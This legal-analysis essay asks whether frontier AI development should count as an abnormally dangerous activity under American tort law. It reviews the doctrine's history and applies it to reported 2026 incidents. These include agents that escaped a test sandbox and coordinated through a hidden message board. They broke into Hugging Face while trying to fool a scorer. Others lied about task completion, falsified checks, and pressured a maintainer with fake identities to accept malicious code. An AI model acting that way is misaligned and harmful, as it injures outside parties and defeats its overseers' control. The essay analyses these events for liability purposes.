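# Should advanced AI development be treated as an ultrahazardous activity?

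## What the law means by an ultrahazardous activity

In American tort law, an ultrahazardous activity is one that remains seriously dangerous even when done with reasonable care. Blasting rock with dynamite is the usual example. Since 2024, some lawyers and campaigners have argued that developing the most capable AI models belongs in the same class. Their argument raises the question of who should pay when an AI system does harm that its maker could not have prevented with reasonable care. It also raises the question of whether requiring the maker to pay would slow development or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

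Tort law lets a person who has been harmed sue whoever caused the harm for compensation. Judges have made most of it case by case, and each of the fifty states has its own version, which the legislature can change by statute. The default rule is negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under this rule everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and anyone who fails to do so must pay for the resulting harm. If a driver hits a cyclist, a court would want to know things such as whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024). If the driver did nothing careless, the cyclist bears the loss.

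Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm he causes, however careful he was. A blaster, for example, must pay if rubble from his dynamite flies further than anyone expected and hits a passer-by.

The choice between the two rules can also change what people do before an accident. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, imagined a construction firm with an ageing crane. Under negligence, the firm may well keep the crane, because an injured neighbour would struggle to prove that a careful firm would have bought a new one. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any accident with the crane, so it has a reason to replace it even if no court would have found it unreasonable to keep the old one.

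### From a burst reservoir to a two-part test

The legal category of ultrahazardous activities goes back to an English case about a flooded mine. John Rylands, a mill owner, had contractors build a reservoir on his land. The water broke through the filled-up shaft of an abandoned coal mine, ran along the old passages and flooded Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring mine. *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) explains why Fletcher's claim was hard to fit into existing law. The contractors had probably been careless, but the doctrine of the day presumably kept Fletcher from suing them. The mill's owners had not known about the old workings, and the arbitrator found that they had not been negligent. Trespass required direct damage, and this damage was indirect. Nuisance required something offensive to the senses or a continuing harm, and the reservoir was neither.

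Fletcher still won. Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that a person who brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the resulting damage even if he was not negligent. The House of Lords agreed in 1868, in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, but Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which later English judges took to mean unusual uses. Courts in New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected the rule in the 1870s, but by the 1930s close to half the American states had adopted it or a rule derived from it.

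The word "ultrahazardous" comes from a Restatement, a summary of the judge-made law in one field. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes the Restatements and appoints a scholar as Reporter to draft the numbered sections. Restatements guide judges and have no legal force of their own, but *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that courts often treat them in effect as statutes.

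The first Restatement of Torts defined an activity as ultrahazardous in 1938 if it "necessarily involves a risk of serious harm" that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was "not a matter of common usage". An activity was in common usage if "the great mass of mankind", or many people in a community, customarily did it. Driving a car already counted as common usage in 1938, but driving a vehicle so heavy that it might crush the water mains under the road did not.

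Apart from blasting, Bohlen had few American cases to build on. In a 1928 California case, an oil well blew out and covered a property about 200 feet away with oil, sand, mud and rocks. The company had to pay even though it had used experienced workers and the best equipment. In a 1931 case, stored dynamite exploded, killing three men and damaging a house more than 900 feet away. Judge Augustus Hand wrote that anyone who engages in such a dangerous activity, "useful though it be", becomes an insurer of his neighbours.

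Boston noticed that these cases required less of plaintiffs than the rule Bohlen drew from them. The courts had let victims win without proving negligence, but Bohlen's definition also required a danger that care could not have removed. A plaintiff under the 1938 text therefore had to show that prevention was impossible, while Fletcher had only needed to show that his mine was flooded. Boston found almost no authority for the extra requirement, but it has remained in every version since.

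William Prosser, the Reporter for the second Restatement, disliked the word "ultrahazardous" and replaced it with "abnormally dangerous". He read most of the cases as depending on location. A large store of petrol, for example, is more dangerous in a crowded district than in open country. He wanted an unsuitable location to be the main requirement, until his advisers objected that nuclear fission is dangerous anywhere. No definition seemed able to cover both atomic energy and a badly placed water tank, so Prosser listed considerations for judges to weigh instead. In 1964 he told the Institute's members that he disliked the result because it was so indefinite. They approved it anyway, and it was published in 1977 as sections 519 and 520 of the Restatement (Second).

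Section 519 makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for the harm it does, however careful he was. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is of that kind:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
2. the likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
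4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where the defendant carries it on;
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

No single factor is formally required, but the third has decided most cases. Boston reviewed roughly a hundred decisions from about thirty-five years and found that plaintiffs rarely succeeded, mostly because the judge believed that reasonable care could reduce the danger to an acceptable level. That standard is much easier for a defendant to meet than the factor's text, which requires considering whether care can *eliminate* the risk. So the usual dispute is about residual risk, the danger that remains after reasonable care, and how much of it a court will tolerate before imposing strict liability.

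In 2010, the Restatement (Third) returned to two conditions, and an activity must meet both. The first condition in section 20, as reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's class materials *Strict Liability*, is that the activity creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm", and does so "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". The second is that the activity is "not one of common usage". The wording no longer includes location or value to the community as a separate test. According to a draft comment quoted in *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009), value to the community is no longer a direct factor in the decision.

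A classroom problem in the same materials illustrates the first condition. A farmer burns the straw on his fields at the end of the season. Although he takes all the proper precautions, about one in ten such fires escapes onto a neighbour's land, usually causing heavy damage. That looks like a highly significant risk on any reading. Whether the burning is also uncommon depends on what the other farmers in the district do with their straw.

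Under the second condition, an activity is common if a large fraction of the community takes part in it. Shavell shows that an activity can also be common when only one company carries it on, if it is pervasive, as when a gas company's pipes run under every street. An industry's small number of firms therefore does not prove that its activity is uncommon.

Tort law is state law, so the newest Restatement of Torts has not replaced the older ones everywhere. Illinois's model jury instructions still use the term "ultrahazardous", which covers the same class of activities as the newer term "abnormally dangerous". Writers on AI often apply the six factors from the 1977 Restatement (Second) of Torts.

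### What belongs to the class, and how aviation left it

Blasting is the leading example of an ultrahazardous activity, followed closely by storing explosives near houses. Keepers of wild animals are also strictly liable, although the third Restatement covers them in a separate section, which applies to animals from categories that have not been generally domesticated and that are likely to injure someone unless restrained. A tiger's owner is therefore liable for a bite whether or not keeping tigers is common. Handling nuclear material is another standard example, and Congress added a special insurance statute for nuclear power in 1957. Crop dusting is less settled. Shavell reports that some courts have found pesticide spraying to be common and others uncommon.

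Danger alone does not make an activity ultrahazardous. According to the notes to the Illinois jury instructions, federal courts refused to impose strict liability for manufacturing PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, or for shipping the chemical acrylonitrile by rail through a metropolitan area.

Flying counted as ultrahazardous from the start. Bohlen used it as an illustration in 1938, reasoning that "even the best constructed and maintained aeroplane" was never wholly under control and might fall on people and buildings. Some legislatures had already adopted the Uniform Aeronautics Act, which the commissioners who draft model state statutes proposed in 1922. It made aircraft owners strictly liable for all damage on the ground. Twenty-three states adopted it, but by 1943 the commissioners themselves regarded it as obsolete.

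The Washington Supreme Court reviewed this history in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987). A pilot had run out of fuel and crash-landed on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, causing $3,199.89 in damage. The trial court held the pilot and the aircraft's owner strictly liable. By then only six states still imposed strict liability for ground damage from aircraft, and they imposed it only on owners. Section 520A of the second Restatement also imposed strict liability for such damage, but Justice Callow found no case that relied on it, and the court declined to follow it.

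Callow then considered the six factors in turn. He found that flying was by then far safer than driving, so the risk was not high. A crash might well cause grave harm, but with federal regulation and steadily improving aircraft, reasonable care could reduce the overall danger enough. Aviation had become common, it was appropriate over populated areas, and its value to the community outweighed its dangers. Crosby would therefore have to prove negligence. Crosby had also argued that strict liability should at least apply to test flights, since the plane had just been fitted with a new type of engine. The court rejected this too, because federal rules governed the design and testing of new and modified aircraft.

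An activity can stop being legally ultrahazardous without new legislation, once careful operators can remove most of the danger and enough people depend on it. A young technology can therefore qualify at first and stop qualifying later. Strict liability applied to early flying while it was hazardous and rare, and stopped applying once flying became safer and more common.

### What the label leaves alone

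Classifying an activity as ultrahazardous neither bans it nor requires anyone to get a licence. In a comment to the first Restatement, Bohlen tied the strict liability rule to activities whose usefulness justifies their unavoidable risk. If the usefulness does not justify the risk, carrying on the activity is itself negligent, and the victim does not need strict liability to recover damages. On this view, a court that classifies an activity as ultrahazardous accepts that it may continue, with those who carry it on paying for the harm it causes.

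The victim must still show that she suffered harm and that the defendant's activity caused it. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect causation to be hard to prove with AI, because someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system played any part in the theft. If the victim's own carelessness contributed to the injury, section 25 of the third Restatement reduces what she can recover.

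Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm whose risk makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry full of dynamite knocks down a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has an ordinary negligence case. Section 20 applies only to physical harm, so it is unclear whether it covers stolen data or lost money.

### How the label reached AI

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) applied the six factors to a widely used tool for predicting which patients need extra care, which favoured white patients over Black ones. She concluded that some uses of AI could count as abnormally dangerous. She proposed combining strict liability with compulsory insurance, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 nuclear statute.

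Weil's essay of the same year instead addressed the development of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. He argued that courts can and should apply the rule they use for blasting to the creation of powerful systems that nobody understands. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had said that frontier development could conceivably qualify as ultrahazardous, but warned that courts are reluctant to add activities to that category.

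More proposals came in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, called for liability rules like those for keepers of wild animals. On 24 July the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, by Alexandra Tsalidis (2026). The bill would declare frontier development abnormally dangerous by statute. On 29 July Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, recommended the doctrine as a ready-made answer to the question of who should pay, but granted that it does nothing to calm fears about existential risk.

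In August, the Mondaq legal commentary *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* suggested that the doctrine might give victims of the break-ins their simplest route to compensation. But in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thought courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

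In an October 2026 editorial reprinted by DT Next, the *New York Times* editorial board used the example of a tiger to explain strict liability, recalled the early treatment of aviation, and wrote that state legislatures can hold AI companies to a higher standard than current law does. It thought the most urgent step was to start bringing lawsuits. Some have begun, though The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reported the same month that courts had mostly not yet confronted the problem. A California nonprofit's suit against OpenAI, one of the first over the Hugging Face break-in, relies on the state's unfair competition law.

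## Does frontier AI development meet the legal test?

A judge would have to decide which activity is at issue before applying either condition of section 20. That is easy for blasting, because one contractor drills the holes, sets the charges and fires them. With a frontier AI model, a company trains it, tests and uses it internally, and releases it, and then customers use it. The likely defendant, the danger and the number of people taking part differ from stage to stage.

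### Training, internal deployment, release or use

Writers have applied the doctrine to different AI activities. Henson looked at the use of a single health-care tool. If the activity is using AI, it doesn't qualify as ultrahazardous, because asking a chatbot for help is now common. Strict liability would also fall on the user, who carries on the activity, and not on the developer. Henson proposes dropping the common-usage factor for AI. A legislature could do that, but a trial judge in a state that follows the third Restatement hardly could.

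Releasing a model may fail the test for a different reason. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts have generally refused to apply this doctrine to people who sell or distribute dangerous things, as opposed to people who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case from Oregon, the court required the danger to come from the activity itself rather than from improper use. A developer whose model helps a criminal write malware is in much the same position as the gun maker. The comparison works less well for an AI agent, a model that carries out long series of actions on a computer by itself, because nobody has used the agent improperly if it attacks a company that neither its developer nor its user told it to attack.

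Internal deployment is the closest match to blasting. According to Ramakrishnan, frontier developers run their most powerful models inside the firm, mainly to speed up their own AI research, and this could seriously endanger outsiders as the models improve. The developer chooses the task, runs the model and expects the benefit, and no customer or criminal is involved in causing the harm. Weil notes that the Hugging Face break-in arose from internal testing, which most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover.

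*Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* is a precedent against singling out testing, since the court refused to make an exception for test flights. But the court relied on the federal rules for testing aircraft, and its reasoning doesn't carry over to AI companies because they work under no comparable rules. Ramakrishnan calls the regulation that applies before a model causes harm "anemic", and according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the agreement on responsible development that the White House arranged with major AI companies in 2026 is nonbinding.

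Training can be dangerous even before a model is put to use. Much of today's training consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model takes real actions on a computer to attempt tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in first reached the internet during training runs in May 2026, so training now carries some of the same danger as internal deployment. The argument for the ultrahazardous label is strongest for these two activities.

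### Is the risk foreseeable and highly significant?

Foreseeability is the easier part of the first condition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) said that the company's models could, without sufficient safeguards, find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems. It called the break-in a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities made loss-of-control incidents possible. Ramakrishnan collects similar statements from elsewhere in the industry. Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In response to a questionnaire from METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, developers reported models that circumvented constraints, falsified checks and lied to users about whether a task was finished. A company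 that has made such statements can hardly argue in court that an agent's break-in was unforeseeable.

This is in tension with one of Henson's arguments for strict liability, that negligence is hard to establish because nobody can predict what AI systems will do. The six factors of 1977, which she applied, do not mention foreseeability, but the newer Section 20 does. Plaintiffs who rely on Section 20 and stress how unpredictable AI is may therefore undermine their own case. They would do better to argue that the general kind of accident is predictable, even if the details are not.

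The developers' warnings also contain a qualification that matters in court. OpenAI was describing what its models can do *without* sufficient safeguards, whereas section 20 concerns the risk that remains once precautions are taken. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which Ramakrishnan quotes, similarly pairs a warning of grave danger with a precaution. Anthropic wrote that very long training tasks and tasks in the real world could plausibly teach a model to seek power, but that it did not currently use them.

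Whether the remaining risk is "highly significant" depends on which danger a plaintiff has in mind. One is that agents break into outside systems fairly often but do limited damage. There is now something like a rate for this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test sessions, Mondaq reports. That is about 8 per cent, close to the one in ten straw fires that escape in the Lewis & Clark classroom problem. But the escaped fires usually cause heavy damage, while the most serious of the institute's cases was an *attempt* to slip malicious code into a real software project. Test sessions are also not a fair sample of everything a developer does with its models. The figure is much better evidence that misbehaviour is frequent than that it is frequently serious.

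The other possibility is that a model permanently escapes human control or helps someone cause a catastrophe. The probability may be small, and nobody can measure it. If the chance of human extinction were one in a thousand, a number chosen only for illustration, the expected death toll would be about eight million, given a world population of roughly eight billion. A blasting contractor's expected toll would be far lower, even with an accident every week.

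A low probability of serious accidents should not by itself keep an activity from being classed as ultrahazardous. Handling nuclear material is classed that way even though serious accidents are rare, probably because one could be so severe. Henson draws a direct parallel with AI, saying that in both cases the creators acknowledged a potentially enormous capacity for harm that they did not fully understand.

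A *disputed* probability is harder to deal with. People argued over how likely a nuclear accident was, but nobody doubted that one could spread radiation. With AI, informed people disagree about whether the events leading to extinction could happen at all. If a judge accepted any positive probability and multiplied it by the world's population, she would have to call many activities abnormally dangerous, including some that worry almost no one. So she would need evidence for the probability itself before giving weight to the size of the harm.

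Critics of the ultrahazardous label argue that advanced AI has neither a record of catastrophic accidents nor agreement among experts about the risk. Dynamite and wild animals, by contrast, had already hurt people when courts imposed strict liability for them, and experts and the public agreed that they were dangerous. One critic added that even Weil accepted that training and deploying advanced AI was very unlikely to fit the legal definition.

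Weil replied in an online comment that this misrepresented him. He does concede in his article that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably not impose strict liability, and that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation". He also expects controversy over whether the risk is highly significant. But he thinks the evidence supports the claim that, even with reasonable care, the risk of catastrophic misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) may remain highly significant. He argues that if courts become persuaded that advanced systems pose a significant risk of human extinction, they should treat developing those systems as abnormally dangerous, because this would follow from the reasons for having the category even though it would extend the category to a new activity.

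This corrects the account of Weil's position but doesn't really answer the point about disagreement. The wording of section 20 partly answers it, since it does not mention expert consensus, and judges regularly decide between experts who disagree. Still, history favours the critics to some extent. Explosives, aeroplanes and atomic energy had all visibly shown what they could do before lawyers classed them as ultrahazardous, whereas Weil's argument would require a court to act before the catastrophe that would prove it right.

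Part of the dispute changed in 2026, when AI agents harmed outside companies. The developer, the victim and independent investigators agree on the main facts of what happened, but they have not reached agreement about the risk of extinction. A cautious judge who wanted to call AI development ultrahazardous would therefore probably base the ruling on the risk that agents escape their developers' control and attack other people's systems, without addressing extinction.

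That choice would also help an ordinary plaintiff, whose harm must come from the danger that made the activity ultrahazardous, as with the pedestrian hit by the dynamite lorry. If the judge applied the label solely because of the risk of extinction, a company whose passwords were stolen would have to show that its loss came from the same kind of danger. In a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, it could plausibly argue that both begin with an agent escaping from control. The argument would be much weaker for someone who had received bad medical advice from a chatbot.

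### What care would have prevented at Hugging Face

The July break-in is the best available case for examining residual risk, because OpenAI and outside investigators have published so much about it. The models were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit security flaws. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test in a highly isolated environment. The models were supposed to have no internet access except through an internal service that fetched software packages. Weil cites two other precautions: a written specification that forbade this kind of conduct, and training meant to make the models follow it.

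OpenAI had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyberattack tasks, and it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It wanted to find out the most that the models could do, and it couldn't learn that if they kept refusing.

The earliest relevant incident occurred on 8 May, well before July, according to CyberScoop (2026) in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files on a site the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get the files through the package service and failed, but it left a file there. Within days other agents were leaving each other notes in the same place, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

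The service broke down on 4 July under the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing. By 8 July agents had found new ways to reach the internet and set up another board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

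METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents' reasoning logs showed that most of the effort went into fooling the test's scoring system, since they had already worked out how to produce the answers. The attack did not raise their scores, and OpenAI later established that its own version of the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to defeat.

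Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it traced the attack to its own agents.

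Several of these facts support the view that ordinary care cannot remove the danger. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws that the company could not have patched beforehand. When it closed some routes, they found others within days. The behaviour also came partly from training, in which models sometimes received rewards after getting round a restriction. Making the test environment more secure would not remove that tendency. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Weil concluded in July that OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless" and that the break-in showed the substantial residual risk that the legal category exists to address.

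The August reports weakened that conclusion. An OpenAI team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue. The leaders who dealt with the breakdown in July did not know what the board meant. OpenAI itself wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". A jury could find a lack of reasonable care in these events without much expertise.

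OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have stopped the attack. These monitors read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI already used them during many training runs and most internal coding work, but had not switched them on for this test. It now says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, OpenAI ran the models with the instructions and software controls of its public ChatGPT product, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than a hundred.

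Both findings should be discounted somewhat. The claim about monitoring concerns the system OpenAI had in August, after studying the incident. A careful company in early July would have had an older one. A hundredfold reduction is very large, but it still leaves some attacks when a company runs thousands of agents. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the experiment. Even so, the findings are strong evidence that affordable precautions would have prevented this break-in, or at least shortened it.

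In a lawsuit, OpenAI's best defence against strict liability would be that reasonable care can control the danger, but its own report would then be strong evidence that it had been negligent. A plaintiff who wanted the activity labelled ultrahazardous would have to play down the missed warnings, although they are the most damaging facts she has against OpenAI. She could plead strict liability and negligence in the alternative, but she could not easily persuade the same jury of both.

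She might avoid this problem by defining the activity more narrowly, as testing dangerous capabilities with the usual safeguards turned off. The hundredfold reduction would then matter less, because the controls that produce it could defeat the purpose of the test. But the missed alerts and absent monitors would still weaken her case, because a company can read its agents' reasoning and stop a run without making the models less capable.

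### Two other kinds of failure

Anthropic's incidents, which came to light in the same month, look more like mistakes. An outside partner had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. Three Claude models were practising attacks on networks they treated as simulated. According to Mondaq, one of the models got into the real systems of three organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of them learned of it only when Anthropic told them months later.

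The incident depended on someone mistakenly connecting that environment to the internet, and a configuration check before the test would presumably have found the error. That points to negligence by the partner, Anthropic, or both. The case is even weaker evidence of uncontrollable behaviour because the model believed the targets were simulated and had been assigned to attack them.

AISI's tests are the better evidence for residual risk. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the set-up worked as intended. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the volunteer who ran a software project to accept its malicious code. It also tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to find and carry out. One agent left public messages about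 its progress, which agents in later runs found and used.

Mondaq considers this the cleaner case for strict liability because there was no broken sandbox (an isolated computer environment for running untrusted software) to blame. The incident shows that two leading developers had not trained this behaviour out of their models, but a careful operator might still have prevented the actions, for example by requiring a person to approve posts to outside sites. The tester was also a government institute using other organisations' models, so the institute was carrying on the activity if the activity is testing, but the developers were if it is training.

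Mondaq goes further, arguing that the summer's incidents settle the third of the 1977 factors, the inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care, because two of the best-resourced laboratories failed to keep their models within bounds. But the laboratories' precautions may have fallen short of reasonable care, so their failures don't prove that such care would be insufficient. In most of the decisions that Boston reviewed, judges required only that the danger be reduced to an acceptable level. On the evidence of 2026, a judge applying that standard would probably not classify frontier AI development as ultrahazardous.

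More incidents could shift the balance, though their number alone would not. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than the company had disclosed publicly. That many failures would suggest a recurring danger, but also that a careful company would have stopped to fix its procedures much sooner. A serious escape would be more telling if the developer had monitored its agents, acted on every alert and kept its other safeguards in place.

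### Common usage

The second condition of section 20 is more favourable to the label. Ramakrishnan counts only a handful of companies at the frontier, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and puts the combined spending of these companies and their cloud-computing partners at hundreds of billions of dollars. Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models are clearly not activities of common usage, "at least with current technology", because they need so much computing power. On this view, the vast number of people who use the finished models doesn't make the activity common, because using a model is not training one.

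This seems right for training but less certain for "deploying". A public chatbot used in a large share of homes and offices somewhat resembles the gas network in Shavell's example of a pervasive activity. A judge who accepted that comparison could call deployment common even though very few companies do it. Internal testing avoids the problem because the public neither takes part in it nor encounters it in daily life.

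Ramakrishnan objects that it will become increasingly difficult to call the development of models with highly dangerous capabilities uncommon, because he expects those capabilities to spread to more developers, including foreign ones. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking skills of Anthropic's newest model and that Chinese open-source models would have them within a year and a half. OpenAI has also written that many models from outside the company, including open-source ones, will soon reach capabilities comparable to those behind the break-in.

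Ramakrishnan's argument is much stronger against labelling the release or use of AI models ultrahazardous than against labelling their training that way. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so running a dangerous agent could become common even if only a few very rich companies could train the next, more powerful model. The number of frontier developers could rise from five to five hundred and still be far from "a large fraction of the community". Blasting is still classed as ultrahazardous even though there are many blasting contractors. The argument would also become strong for training if the cost of training fell far enough, as Weil's own qualification about current technology implies.

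Under section 20, AI development could stop counting as abnormally dangerous simply by becoming widespread, even if it became no safer. That would be stranger than what happened with aviation, which became safer as well as more common. A plaintiff in a state that still uses the six factors would have more room to argue that AI development is still abnormally dangerous, because common usage is only one of them.

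### What the courts have decided

As of December 2026, no known ruling had addressed whether AI development is abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Courts have begun to hear tort suits about general-purpose models, but the first large group mostly concerns chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence. A federal court in Florida let one of these suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go forward in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

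The reported claims over the break-ins rest on law other than the ultrahazardous-activity doctrine. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a California nonprofit, relies on the state's computer-crime statute and unfair competition law, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). Florida's attorney general wants an injunction against developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. California sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, seeking damages and an order to stop the conduct.

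The plaintiffs mostly describe carelessness. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026) reports the nonprofit's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, summed up the law as a rule against building or testing dangerous things "without proper safeguards". OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a sensible reply to an accusation of carelessness, but it would help the plaintiff in a strict liability case, because section 20 describes the kind of danger that every developer runs into, however careful.

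## The objection that software is the wrong kind of danger

A plaintiff might persuade a judge that frontier AI development remains seriously dangerous however careful the developers are, and still lose because it is the wrong kind of danger. Courts developed strict liability for things like explosives, gas and stored water, which injure people and wreck buildings nearby. Software mostly does other kinds of harm, often far from its maker and while someone else is using it. Most software is also so ordinary that a court would hesitate to put any of it in the same category as explosives.

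### Stolen data and lost money

Section 519 of the 1977 Restatement covers harm to "the person, land or chattels of another" (chattels are movable belongings). Section 20 of the third Restatement covers only physical harm, which means injury to the body or damage to land or tangible property. Most cyberattacks cause no such harm. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on servers and copied files, and no injury or broken machine is known.

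Victims of such attacks also face an older rule against recovering "pure" economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from harm to the plaintiff's own body or property. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat lost the use of it during the repair. They could not recover because they didn't own the propeller. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a carelessly prepared audit report. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim against the accountants, fearing that accountants would otherwise owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of strangers. The same concern applies to software, since one attack on a cloud company could interrupt the business of all its customers, and of their customers too.

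Tort law still allows recovery for financial losses that follow from damage to the plaintiff's property. If a cyberattack overheats a factory's furnace and destroys it, the owner can claim for the furnace and for the profits she loses while it is out of use. A customer whose order arrives late as a result has lost only money and generally has no tort claim. If the attacker had instead copied the factory's designs and sold them to a competitor, the owner would be in much the same position as that customer, however large her loss.

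Ramakrishnan uses an example to show how odd the results of the rule against pure economic loss can be. A parrot trained by a famous stock trader escapes and makes intelligent-sounding remarks about the markets, and a listener loses money by acting on them. The trader owes the listener nothing, even if he should have foreseen the loss. Under existing doctrine, a developer who carelessly releases a model that defrauds people also owes them nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should change this. But his example concerns negligence, so the rule is no reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. It is an obstacle for most victims of data theft under both.

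Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of injury and property damage, not financial loss or data theft. He replies that courts could extend the doctrine, especially to cyberattacks that cause physical harm. An agent that can break into a company's servers might also break into those of a hospital or a power station, and Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that could attack critical infrastructure and cause thousands of deaths.

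Porcaro's answer only half succeeds, because physical harm matters twice in a lawsuit. The judge has to find that the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm, and the plaintiff has to show that she suffered such harm. His answer helps with the finding about risk, although the evidence of that risk is still mostly forecasts. It does not help a company that has lost only data. If a court classified the testing of hacking agents as ultrahazardous because one of them might black out a city, people hurt in a blackout could rely on the ruling, but Hugging Face probably could not.

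Courts have widened the doctrine before, as New York's highest court did in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*. Contractors digging a tunnel had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn, wrecking it. Since 1893 New York had required proof of negligence unless a blast physically invaded the plaintiff's property, for example by throwing rocks onto it. Spano alleged only concussion damage. The court abandoned the distinction because courts before 1893 had focused on the likelihood that an explosion in a built-up area would do damage, however the damage came about.

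Extending strict liability to stolen files would be a larger step than the court took in Spano's case. Spano had lost part of a building, and the court changed only the rule on how a blast had to reach it. To compensate the owner of copied files, a court would have to change what counts as harm and also set aside the economic-loss rule. Deleted or corrupted data is a better candidate for strict liability, because the owner no longer has what she had before.

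### Makers, sellers and users

In July 1982, an inmate breaking out of an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett in the head with a .22 handgun small enough to wear as an ornament on a belt buckle. Burkett sued the manufacturers. A federal court dismissed his claims for negligence and for a defective product, so he argued instead that designing, making and marketing such a gun was itself an ultrahazardous activity. The federal court referred the question to the Oregon Supreme Court, which rejected the argument in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985).

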